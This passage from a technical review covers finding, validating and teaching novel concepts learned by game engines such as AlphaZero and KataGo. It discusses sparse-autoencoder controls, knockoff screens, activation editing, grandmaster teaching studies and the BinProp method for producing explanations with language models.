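novelty = min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖²

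The h's are directions from human games, the a's are directions from AlphaZero's games, and the β's and γ's are the weights that minimize the errors. The score is positive if AlphaZero's directions reconstruct v with a smaller error than the human directions do. If v has length 1 and the errors are 0.74 with the human directions and 0.70 with AlphaZero's, the novelty is 0.04.

The preprint takes the h's and a's from the columns of U, but those have the wrong length. At layer 19, each table has 17,184 rows, one for each position, and 16,384 columns, one for each number in the activation. A column of U therefore has 17,184 entries and v has 16,384, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. The formula needs the columns of V, which have 16,384 entries and are directions in the same space as v. The thesis also uses the columns of U. The calculation would not run as printed, so the error is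 probably only a slip in the write-up, perhaps from a version in which each position was a column.

A vector passed if it could be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games for every value of k that Schut and colleagues tried. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the vectors that had passed the teaching test. At these rates, about 240 of 10,000 candidates would pass the teaching test and about 175 would pass both.

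Passing at every k is less demanding than it sounds because the directions are at right angles to each other, so adding one leaves the contribution of the earlier ones unchanged. A vector that is well ahead at k = 1,000 will usually still be ahead at k = 1,100. The filter also sets no minimum size for the difference. And since the vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, they may fit those games slightly better whether or not they represent anything new. Running the filter on vectors for familiar ideas, found in the same way from the same games, would show how many of those pass. If 70 per cent did, the filter would be of little use for identifying new ideas.

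Even a perfect comparison would only compare sets of games, not what people know. A grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in human games because opponents see it coming and prevent it. The filter would then accept a familiar idea as new. It could also reject an idea that is new to people, because both tables contain AlphaZero's activations, and a position from a human game can activate a concept that neither player had. If AlphaZero had an idea for using the queen that people lack, and chances to use it came up in thousands of human games, the idea's direction would be prominent in both tables and the filter might reject it.

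Schut acknowledges that novelty is partly subjective, because any complex new idea will be related to known ones, and any description of it in words will resemble existing ideas. She offers the comparison of games as a more objective substitute. This helps rank candidate concepts, but a network trained to imitate people would give a more direct comparison with human play.

In one concept prototype found this way, White's pieces are active on the side of the board with Black's king, and most players would continue there by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup on the other side, which Schut and colleagues say is the only way to keep an advantage. Players already have words for regrouping and for switching sides, so if there is a new idea here, it is about recognising when to do so.

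### A version for KataGo or Leela Zero

Nobody seems to have used this method on a Go engine. A clear advantage is that each line of play comes with its own history of earlier boards, which a researcher would have to invent if she edited a position by hand. Both projects also released networks throughout their training, so she could choose two late ones about 75 Elo points apart.

A researcher using KataGo should check what changed in training between the two networks being compared. If the later network had trained on more positions with large rings of stones, many of the disagreements would be about rings. The researcher might then rediscover that a surrounded ring can die, which people already know.

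The rule for rejected lines needs the biggest change. In Go, many moves are nearly equal, especially early in the game. The errors of a fifth of a point that Morse describes would rarely change the chance of winning by ten percentage points, so the threshold used for chess would exclude positions where a subtle concept might matter. The researcher could instead use KataGo's score estimate to keep rejected lines that lose between half a point and three points, and confirm the loss with a much longer search. A difference in visits alone should not be enough to count a line as rejected, since the search may visit one of two equal moves more often only because the policy rated it higher.

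Two lines can also contain the same moves in a different order, which is common in Go because exchanges in separate corners often do not affect each other. If the chosen line has an exchange in the upper left and then one in the lower right, and the rejected line has the same exchanges in reverse order, both end in the same position. Such pairs should be excluded because no concept distinguishes the two lines.

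Search results also become less reliable further into a line. Suppose a search runs 10,000 simulations, and at each step the most popular move receives 60 per cent of the visits. Ten moves into the preferred line, only about 60 visits remain. A rejected line that starts with 10 per cent of the visits would have about 10 left, so its moves would be hardly better than the policy's first guesses. The researcher should therefore run a new search after every move of each line.

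Ten moves are also a small part of a game of Go, too few to show the benefit of a move like AlphaGo's move 37. A much longer line would not solve this, because the two games soon have little in common. A better method would be to have the engine play, say, 50 games from the end of each line and average the activations across the games after 10, 30 and 100 moves. A lasting difference between the averages would be easier to attribute to the original choice than a difference between two single games.

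The vector should also be shorter, with the same 256 weights used at every point. Separate weights for each point would make it even easier to fit one position by accident, and they could separate two lines merely by where the stones were played. For each channel, the researcher can sum the activations at all points near a move in either line, using the same points for both lines. The total then depends more on what the network computes there and less on exactly where each stone is.

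One position can still supply too few comparisons to test 256 weights. Twenty positions with 40 comparisons each supply 800, which no vector is likely to satisfy by accident. Some will be noisy, so the fit should allow a few failures:

minimise ‖v‖₁ + C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ) such that v · (z⁺ᵢ − z⁻ᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Each ξᵢ measures how far comparison i falls short of the margin of 1, and C sets the penalty for falling short. The margin rules out the zero vector as long as C is large enough. If C is too small, the zero vector minimizes the objective even though it fails every comparison.

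The twenty positions used to fit a vector have to share a concept, but nobody knows in advance which positions do. One approach is to fit a vector to a single position, find other positions where it separates the chosen line from the rejected one, and refit it to all of them. After a few rounds, the researcher should test the vector on games she has not used and count how often it separates the lines in random positions. A vector that does so almost everywhere probably tracks who is ahead, and one that works only on its original position is overfitted. A real concept should also have a counterpart in each of the board's eight orientations.

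The weaker of the two late networks is the natural student for the teaching test. Its score should be the average number of points its moves lose, according to a long search by the stronger network. This is fairer than counting matching top moves, because in Go a different move may be just as good. The double comparison with random positions would still be necessary, and those positions should also be ones where the two networks disagree. Otherwise the student would have more to learn from the prototypes simply because it started out wrong about them.

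The novelty filter needs human games from before March 2016, because professionals have copied engines since then. The researcher could take one position from each game and match the two sets by move number. If she used all 92,416 numbers per position, she would need more than 92,416 positions from each side and a table of about 34 gigabytes for each. With the shared weights, each position takes only 256 numbers, so she can repeat the comparison with dozens of samples. She should also run vectors for atari and eyes through the filter. Every Go player knows those ideas, so if their vectors often pass, passing is weak evidence that a new candidate is novel.

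## Checking that a candidate is real, used by the engine and new to players

The methods above can produce thousands of candidates from one Go engine. Most will be accidents, internal bookkeeping or familiar ideas, and professional players have time to review a few dozen at most. A researcher should start with the checks that need only a computer, then test whether the engine uses the candidate, and ask people last.

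### Random directions as a baseline

A candidate from a sparse autoencoder may reflect the autoencoder more than the engine. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began by testing this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 directions out of a possible 3,200. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with a dictionary of 3,200 features. When some true directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common, so an autoencoder may miss a concept that matters in only one position in a thousand.

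Korznikov and colleagues then compared fully trained autoencoders on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, with versions that kept some of their random starting values. One version kept all its directions fixed. Another could adjust each direction, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its starting point. (Cosine similarity is the inner product of two directions of length 1. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.) A third version kept its encoder fixed, so chance largely decided what each feature responded to. These are the averages of three runs for one type of autoencoder:

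| Measure | Fully trained | Nearly random directions | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature for a known concept | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Success at editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Features with nearly random directions were also almost as easy to describe in words as trained ones, with scores of 0.88 and 0.90.

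No single random version does well on everything, so Korznikov and colleagues overstate their case when they say that the random versions match the trained ones. Across two language models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on known concepts and in 20 of 30 on editing. But the gaps are small enough that a clear description or a successful edit is weak evidence that any one feature is real.

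For Go, the researcher would train the same random versions on the engine's activations, then rank their features by effect and unfamiliarity, as before. A candidate fails if these random features often rank as high. An untrained network is another useful control, as it is with probes. A candidate also fails if a linear model can predict the candidate's strength well from the untrained network's activations.

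### Training the dictionary again

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so a second run on the same activations may find different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature from one run with its best match in another. They counted a feature as shared if the pair's encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs that each learned 32,768 features from a small language model shared 42 per cent of them. Runs that learned about 131,000 features from a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Some of the features that appeared in just one run had a clear meaning.

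Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on another small model, GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75 per cent of the others, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. Stability evidently varies a lot between set-ups. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap decreased with larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

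Removing the unstable features had little effect on the language model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate for how rarely they were active. Yet together they occupied much the same region of the activations in every run. The autoencoders seem to have divided that region differently each time. For example, a Go engine might store two numbers for a corner, the size of Black's territory and the safety of Black's stones. One autoencoder could learn a feature for each number, while another learned one for "large but unsafe" and one for "small but safe". Both would describe the corner equally well, but none of their feature directions would match.

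A candidate that reappears in only one or two of ten new dictionaries fails as a single feature, but the researcher should check whether a small group of directions around it recurs. She should also count how often random directions match an entry in the new dictionaries. Two random directions in a 256-dimensional space almost never reach a similarity of 0.7, but if the activations vary mainly along 20 directions, a random direction would have about three accidental matches in a dictionary of 16,384 entries.

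The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had missed information that they captured. The other features in the larger dictionary overlapped with features in the smaller one, sometimes with several at once.

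Leask and colleagues tested whether features in a large dictionary could be broken down further by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 of them. It represented each as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. They conclude that autoencoders do not find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and cannot be broken down further.

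The procedure used by Leask and colleagues might also reveal the parts of an unnamed Go feature. But the parts they found accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions, so a new idea could be in the remainder. The researcher should therefore check whether the engine chooses the same moves when the named parts replace the candidate.

### Turning the board and changing what should not matter

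A candidate fails if it has few or no counterparts in the board's other seven orientations, because it is then probably bookkeeping.

The researcher then tests the candidate on games she has not used. Checking whether the new positions where it is most active resemble the old ones cannot reveal positions where it should be active and isn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such gaps in a language model. They gave another language model 15 examples that activated a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the feature too. Of 1,347 features that were easy to describe, 82 were activated by no more than half of the new texts, and 23 by no more than a fifth. Human judges found 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83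 per cent of further real examples, so poor texts do not explain the failures.

The engine can generate new positions for testing a candidate. The researcher takes a corner where the candidate is active and has the engine play four more moves on the far side of the board. This leaves the corner and the player to move unchanged, and the new position still comes from realistic play. A candidate about that corner should stay active unless the new moves affect a ladder or a ko there. If it often becomes inactive, it may depend on the exact board position.

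A candidate may also fail to activate where expected because a more specific feature activates instead. Tian and colleagues describe this happening with general features, such as one for mathematics that is inactive when a feature for algebra is active. If a candidate is always inactive when one particular other feature is active, the two probably cover parts of the same concept.

### How many survivors are accidents

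Anyone who tests 500 features for a link with the engine's choices will find some links by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with knockoffs, a method from statistics. A knockoff is a fake copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but contains no information about the outcome beyond what the real features provide. A single regression then predicts the outcome from all the real features and all the fakes, and each feature gets the score

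W = |weight of the real feature| − |weight of its fake|

For a useless feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones lie above t. The method keeps everything above the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the share of false discoveries the researcher will accept on average. If 40 features lie above 0.12 and three lie below −0.12, the ratio is 4/40, or 0.1.

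Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features from a small language model and tested which ones predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive. With q set to 0.1, the method kept 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features fell below the matching negative threshold.

The other 75 per cent may still carry relevant information, although Enkhbayar infers that they don't, because the method limits false discoveries, not missed ones, and can reject an informative feature that largely duplicates another. He also interprets the most negative scores as signs of misleading features, but useless features get negative scores by chance, and the method relies on this. The 10 per cent limit on false discoveries may not hold here, because it requires fake features that behave like the real ones. Enkhbayar drew his fakes from a normal distribution, whereas sparse features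 are often exactly zero.

A Go researcher could use one position per game, and the outcome could be whether the engine and a network trained to imitate people prefer different moves. To check the fakes, she can make up an outcome that depends on ten features she chooses, run the method, and count how many other features it keeps. A candidate that fails the screen may still be real, but it should be studied after those that pass.

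### What a Hex engine recognised and what it did

So far nothing shows that the engine uses the candidate. Lovering and colleagues studied both recognition and use in Hex. They examined an AlphaZero-type agent for a 9 by 9 board at 21 points in its training, using nine patterns that people teach to new players. Seven of the patterns help a player. In a bridge, for instance, two pieces have two empty cells between them, and if the opponent fills one, the player fills the other and connects. The other two mark cells that nobody should fill. A dead cell cannot affect the result whichever colour occupies it, and a captured cell in effect already belongs to one player.

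Lovering and colleagues tested whether the agent recognized each pattern by fitting linear probes on about 2,000 boards per pattern and scoring them on 500 others. To test whether the agent used the patterns, they built 100 boards for each. On the boards for the seven helpful patterns, the opponent attacked the pattern, and the agent would win if it responded correctly and lose otherwise. For dead and captured cells, they had the agent play the game out and checked that it never filled one.

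By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful patterns to win. Its play with tree search began to improve about halfway through training, before the probe results did (except for ladders, whose probes had low selectivity). A researcher who relied on probes at that stage could have concluded that the agent did not represent bridges when it was already starting to win with them. Lovering and colleagues think the search finds a pattern first and the network then learns it by imitating the search.

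At the end of training, the agent still filled dead and captured cells in 25 per cent of the tests. It may not have fully learned these patterns, since the probes for them did less well than those for other patterns. But its training rewarded winning regardless of speed, so a wasted move in a won game carried no penalty. In one position with a certain win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. An engine may therefore fail to use a concept it has learned when using it would not affect the result.

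Lovering and colleagues did not test whether the agent and the probes made mistakes on the same boards. They also acknowledge that every test of a helpful pattern required the agent to stop an opponent who was about to win, so the agent might have passed many of them by using one general habit.

A Go version of the test should use close games in which the move the candidate concept favors decides the result, and it should run the policy network with and without search. If the engine finds the right move only with search, it may be calculating the move rather than using the concept. The researcher should also record the move's probability, not just whether it ranks first, because in Hex the correct move's score started to rise well before the agent chose it.

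### Predicting what a change will do

To test directly whether the engine uses the candidate, the researcher changes it inside the engine and runs the remaining layers, as in activation patching. She should write down beforehand which move she expects to become more likely and which less. Then she removes the candidate from the engine's activations in positions where it is active, and adds it in similar positions where it is not.

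If editing a candidate direction changes the engine's move, the tester still needs controls to show that the engine uses that concept. Korznikov and colleagues found that nearly random directions worked as well as trained ones for editing, but their test learned which of tens of thousands of features to change. With that much freedom, even poor directions can combine into a good edit. Testing one fixed direction allows no such freedom, but the tester should still repeat the edit with a random direction of the same length and with another feature that is active in the same positions. A candidate fails if the controls shift the predicted move as much, or if moves change all over the board. Such widespread changes suggest that the edit has damaged the engine's general processing.

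### A network that learned from people

To judge whether a candidate is new, researchers can look for it in a network that learned only from human games. KataGo has such a network. Its download page, *Extra Networks*, dates the network to July 2024 and describes it as trained to predict the moves of players of all ranks and periods. According to the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, users can set it to imitate a given rank, or professional play in a chosen year as far back as 1800. KataGo's main self-play run has had networks of the same design, b18c384nbt, since March 2023, so a difference between one of those and the human-trained network is less likely to come from architecture.

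The researcher runs both networks on the same positions and trains a dictionary of the same size on each. She then matches features that are active at the same points on the same boards, and keeps the self-play features that have no match. She cannot compare the directions themselves, because channel 50 in one network is unrelated to channel 50 in the other.

Some of these will lack a partner only because the second dictionary missed or split it. For each remaining candidate, she therefore fits a linear model that predicts its strength from the imitation network's full activations, and does the same with a second self-play engine such as Leela Zero. The useful quantity is the difference on new games:

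gap = r² from the other self-play engine − r² from the imitation network

If both values are low, the candidate may be a peculiarity of one engine. If both are high, the imitation network also has the information. A large gap means self-play engines share something the imitation network lacks. The gap compares what two networks learned, unlike the rank-based novelty score used for chess, and it concerns one candidate at a time, unlike the overall correlation between probe scores.

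Self-play engines can share a mistaken idea. KataGo and Leela Zero both misjudge large rings of stones, so a feature for this faulty idea of a living group might well appear in both and not in the imitation network. A long search should be used to confirm that moves based on the candidate gain points.

Playing strength could also explain a gap, because a stronger network may represent familiar ideas more accurately. Comparing the imitation network with an early self-play network that plays about as well when neither uses search can help test this. If the early network already represents the candidate, strength is probably not the reason for the gap.

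An imitation network may also lack a feature that people have. It learns only what helps to predict moves, and some knowledge is rarely visible in the next move. If a professional sees a trap 20 moves ahead and avoids it, the record may contain only a quiet move with several other possible explanations. Professionals also work out sequences in their heads before they play, which a network cannot fully reproduce in one pass. Most recorded games are by weaker players, so learning an idea known only to a few hundred professionals does little to improve the network's overall accuracy. The network might also have learned the idea in a form that a linear model cannot detect.

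The opposite error is possible too, because the July 2024 network also learned from games by professionals who had studied engines. Setting it to the year 2015 changes the moves it predicts but doesn't remove what it learned from later games. A safer comparison would be a network trained from random weights on games played before March 2016.

### Asking for a name, then asking professionals

The remaining candidates go through the decision trees described earlier. The trees cannot rule out a match with a loosely defined term such as "good shape", so professional players do the last check.

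To test whether a candidate is new to players, the researcher can show a professional a few examples without comment, then present pairs of similar corners where the candidate is active in only one. The professional has to pick the corner that belongs with the examples. Someone who already has the idea should do this well, even without a word for it. Showing ten examples and asking whether they look familiar is less useful, because every corner looks like some other corner and the professional will nearly always say yes.

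Old game records provide a second test. If professionals before 2016 played the candidate's move more often in corners where the engine recommends it than in similar corners where it does not, they were probably acting on the idea. That would be evidence that the idea is not new, even if nobody today can explain it.

### Feature C from start to finish

We can now apply all the checks to the invented feature C from the first section, which is active in certain corners with a small Black enclosure and a white stone nearby. Suppose the researcher found it in KataGo and noticed that, in those corners, the policy favours an attachment, a white stone played directly against one of Black's. She decides in advance what would count as failure.

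| Check | Result for C | Failure would have been |
|---|---|---|
| Rank against random directions | 0.059; best of 2,000 random families 0.019 | random families often as high |
| Ten new dictionaries | reappears in 9 | fewer than 5 |
| Other seven orientations | counterpart in all 7 | counterparts in 1 or 2 |
| Four moves on the far side of the board | still active in 174 of 200 corners | fewer than 100 |
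| Knockoffs for 400 families | W = 0.31; threshold 0.12 | below 0.12 |
| Removing C where it is active | attachment falls from 46% to 19%; with a control, to 44% | similar falls |
| Adding C to similar corners | attachment rises from 8% to 27%; with a control, to 9% | similar rises |
| Predicting C from other networks | r² of 0.71 from Leela Zero, 0.30 from pre-2016 imitation | no clear gap |
| Predicting C from named terms | r² of 0.41 | above 0.9 |

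The knockoff screen kept 40 of the 400 families, and about four of those 40 are probably false, so passing it is only weak evidence for C. The changes to the activations are much stronger evidence. Both had effects in the direction she predicted, and the controls had almost no effect. In a long search, the attachment gains 0.6 points over White's best alternative where C is active and loses 0.9 points in the similar corners, so KataGo is right to distinguish the two cases. An early self-play network no stronger than the imitation network predicts C with an r² of 0.64, so a difference in strength is unlikely to explain the gap.

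She then gives 20 pairs of corners to each of eight professionals. Together they choose correctly in 86 of 160 cases, where guessing would give about 80. But one of them gets 17 out of 20. If all eight were guessing, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 1 per cent. This professional has no word for what the corners have in common, but says that Black's stones there "look heavier than they are".

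In professional games from before March 2016, White played the attachment in 54 of 900 corners where C is active (6 per cent) and in 90 of 1,800 similar corners (5 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

C is a real, unnamed concept that KataGo uses. Professionals do not seem to have acted on it before 2016, and most still do not recognise it. But it is not beyond human knowledge, because one professional already seems to know it, perhaps from years of studying engines.

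## Putting a candidate into words and teaching it to players

Seven of the eight professionals in the invented test did not recognise feature C. The researcher could teach it to them by showing them example corners and letting them work out what the corners have in common. She could also describe C, either in ordinary Go terms or as a short program, or she could coin a word for it and use that word with them until they apply it to the right corners.

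### Four grandmasters and 52 puzzles

Schut and colleagues taught by example, hoping that very strong chess players could pick up AlphaZero's concepts from positions alone, without any new language. They used prototypes of concepts they had found by comparing AlphaZero's chosen and rejected lines of play. The journal version of their paper describes the four students as top grandmasters and current and former world champions.

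In the study, each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages. Each phase had four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, so there were apparently 12 or 16 puzzles, and the percentages fit those totals:

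| Player | Before teaching | After teaching | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 5 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 3 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 2 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 1 |

Together, the four players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is a large gain for people who were already among the best in the world, but the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. All four improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each player had been equally likely to get better or worse.

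A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The players solved different puzzles before and after the teaching, and the later ones may have been easier. Schut and colleagues could have checked this by giving half of the players the two sets in the opposite order. The players may also have become used to the format, or learned something general about the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. A grandmaster who had learned only to distrust obvious captures would solve more puzzles like the one with the queen's retreat to the first rank, without having learned any particular concept. Including positions where the obvious move is best would reveal that habit.

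Counting only AlphaZero's move as correct also meant that the study measured agreement with AlphaZero, not playing strength. A grandmaster who found a different but equally good move would have received no credit, and someone could learn to guess AlphaZero's first move without knowing how to follow it up.

The preprint says that the results show an improvement in finding moves that agree with AlphaZero's, while the journal version says, somewhat more carefully, that they "suggest an improvement". The journal abstract still presents the study as showing that machines can teach at the highest human level.

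The players failed to learn at least one concept, but four puzzles may have been too few to teach it. A Go student sees a common joseki hundreds of times before playing it well.

Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters' comments showed they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. The researchers also found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them. Their best label for the queen retreat is roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would also fit thousands of positions where the retreat would be a mistake.

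They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it connects with which positions. A grandmaster who sees an exposed king thinks of attacking it, and years of experience make other plans less likely to come to mind. AlphaZero formed its own connections during self-play. If so, the grandmasters may have learned to consider a familiar plan in positions where they would have overlooked it. That is useful, but it is closer to weighing known ideas differently than to learning one that nobody had.

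### How a Go version could avoid these problems

For feature C, the researcher could randomly divide the professionals into two groups. One group studies corners where C is active, along with KataGo's continuations. The other spends the same amount of time on corners where C is inactive but KataGo's move is equally surprising and gains about as many points. Both groups then choose moves in new corners, some with C active and some without. She scores each move by the points it loses, as in the test with student networks.

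In positions where C is active, the group that studied C should improve more than the other group, but not in other positions. If both groups improve equally, they have learned something about KataGo's style or about the test.

Such a study needs many more answers than the chess experiment had. Suppose the trained group would find a good move in 50 per cent of the new corners and the control group in 40 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researcher would need nearly 400 answers from each group. With 20 corners per player, that is about 20 professionals in each group, and probably more, because one player's answers are not independent. Recruiting 40 professionals would be expensive. Strong amateurs are easier to find, but they may not be ready to learn C.

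### What Go players have learned since AlphaGo

Go professionals have been learning from engines for ten years without anyone extracting concepts for them. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how engines have changed elite play, describes a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' decisions stayed about the same until a free engine based on deep learning came out in 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off two percentage points above the old level. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

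Players had examples of superhuman moves from March 2016, when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in public, before they had an engine to use themselves. Their decisions improved only once they could enter their own positions and see how an engine rated each alternative. This suggests that watching the moves was not enough to improve their play.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues found a natural experiment that supports this explanation. Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new engine and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Army players may also have had less time to practise, and a small group can improve without the change reaching statistical significance. Still, the result fits the timing that Choi and colleagues found.

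If access to analysis matters this much, a lesson on C should let players try their own moves and see why those moves fail, rather than just show them KataGo's solution. The control group should then do an equal amount of ordinary study with KataGo. Professionals already study this way, so the experiment should test whether lessons built around C teach them more.

In 2023, Shin and colleagues reported that human players made better decisions and played more novelly after the new engines arrived. *Computers and chess masters* takes this as a sign that engines helped players devise unexplored strategies. According to Beheim (introduced below), Shin and colleagues argue that players do not just copy the engines' innovations blindly, and that the engines also improve human reasoning.

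A new move in a human game may not be the player's own idea, though. If a professional memorised it from KataGo, it would be new to the human record and probably good, because KataGo chose it. Novelty and quality would then rise together even if players had learned no new concepts. Shin Jinseo's 50 memorised moves against KataGo show how much a professional can learn this way.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found much less change. He analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and concluded that engines had caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' findings because Beheim's measures rely on the first two moves of the game, which most players put near the corners whatever they believe about the rest of the opening. A new joseki would hardly affect these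 measures, and neither would a concept like C, which needs three stones in a corner before it can apply.

Beheim also describes how, in 1996, Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, criticised the eighth move of a particular opening. The move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate, but professionals soon stopped playing it. They may have understood his reasons, or they may simply have trusted him. Similarly, when players take up a move that KataGo recommends, we can't tell from the game records whether they understand the idea behind it or simply trust the engine.

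*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research comparing moves from the last 300 years of human games with those chosen by an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero. Players' moves increasingly matched the engine's over that time, and agreement has risen steeply since 2017. This convergence began long before players could consult the engine, which suggests that they could have discovered much of its knowledge themselves.

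Researchers can try to separate memory from understanding by checking where in the game players improved. Memorised sequences help in the opening, where the same positions recur. Better moves in a complicated fight after move 100 are harder to explain by memory, because the exact position has almost certainly never occurred before.

### Descriptions that a computer can run

With examples alone, each player has to guess what the corners have in common, and two players may guess differently. A written description makes the guess explicit, and if it is precise enough, a computer can test it on thousands of positions.

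Press and Golubev call their method for producing such descriptions BinProp, short for "binary properties". The language model writes each yes-or-no test as a short Python function with a name and a one-sentence description, and the computer runs it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. In chess, for example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones.

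BinProp keeps a test if this gap is more than one percentage point and the test does not largely repeat an existing one. If an older test is also true in over 70 per cent of the winning positions where a new test is true, the new test can only replace the older one, and only if it has a larger gap. The model receives feedback on its proposal and tries again, for 100 rounds in all.

To explain a move, BinProp picks tests from this collection that separate four positions reached after the move from four reached after a weaker one. The explanation is then scored on 24 new positions: eight that follow the good move and keep its advantage, eight that follow the weaker move, and eight that follow the good move but lose its advantage through a late mistake. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies. This penalizes explanations such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which separated one pair of groups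 but was also true after the late mistake.

Language models do very badly without the collection. Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, averaged 0.031 when Press and Golubev asked it directly for explanations and 0.296 when they used BinProp. All eight models improved in chess, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

These scores are hard to interpret. Tossing a coin for every position would average about 0.35, more than any of the eight models, so a random function would be a useful control. Tests that give the same answer everywhere score very low, and one that is true in all 24 positions gets 0 even though it is right about the first eight. An average of 0.296 therefore does not mean that 30 per cent of an explanation is right. Better evidence that the scores measure something real comes from using sets of ten tests to choose between moves. When Press and Golubev did this,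 the sets with higher scores agreed more often with Stockfish (a correlation of 0.66).

Fifteen titled chess masters also compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.5 to 70.9. The interval includes 50, so the masters may have had no real preference. When two masters judged the same pair, they agreed only 63 per cent of the time. Press and Golubev did not test whether either method's explanations helped the masters find good moves.

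A description also tells us little about whether something is one idea. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 chess tests combine several ideas. Chess players have no word for the combination in one of these tests, and they don't need one. The test is true if material is equal and at least one of three other conditions holds: the opponent has a badly placed bishop, the player has three secure advanced pawns, or the queens are gone and the player has more pawns on the side far from the enemy king.

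### Go explanations and feature C

For Go, Press and Golubev took positions from games between strong players and rated them with KataGo. All eight models again did better with BinProp than without it:

| Model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.159 | 0.314 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.181 | 0.303 |
| Opus 5 | 0.190 | 0.301 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.245 | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (the lowest with BinProp) | 0.051 | 0.149 |

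Press and Golubev give no confidence intervals for Go. Some tests are for territory and influence, and others count stones in groups with only one or two liberties. The latter use literal liberties, so they don't measure Wu's fighting liberties.

The Go positions also leave out most of the subtle differences between engines and people, because the best move in each position had to be at least 7.5 points better than the next best. The attachment that KataGo prefers where C is active gains only 0.6 points, so it would not appear in this test. The functions also receive only the stones and which side to judge, not the earlier moves, so they cannot tell whether the ko rule forbids a capture.

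Press and Golubev applied the method to AlphaGo's move 37 as well. They compared it with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives, following each for eight moves, and show three existing tests that are true after move 37 but false after the others. Existing terms can therefore describe something that sets move 37 apart. But this is a weak result, because a large collection will often contain such tests by luck. If each test were true or false at random after each of the four moves, one in 16 would fit the pattern. Opus 5's collection of 35 Go tests would then contain about two. (In practice the four positions share most of their stones, so the tests would agree more often and fewer would fit.)

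Press and Golubev compared BinProp, which doesn't use the engine's internals, with an earlier method that does. The earlier method ranks 21 concept probes on Leela Chess Zero and passes the top five concepts to a language model, which uses them to write a commentary. With Fable 5, the earlier method scored 0.051 against BinProp's 0.296. The comparison slightly favours BinProp, because the earlier method needed an extra step to turn its commentary into code, but it suggests that labels read from an engine don't automatically make good explanations.

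The same loop would be useful for C with one change. The language model would try to write a program that distinguishes corners where C is active from similar corners where it is inactive, rather than winning positions from losing ones. A language model can propose new properties, whereas the decision trees described earlier can only combine those a researcher has listed. If its program predicts C almost perfectly in new corners, existing ideas are enough to describe C.

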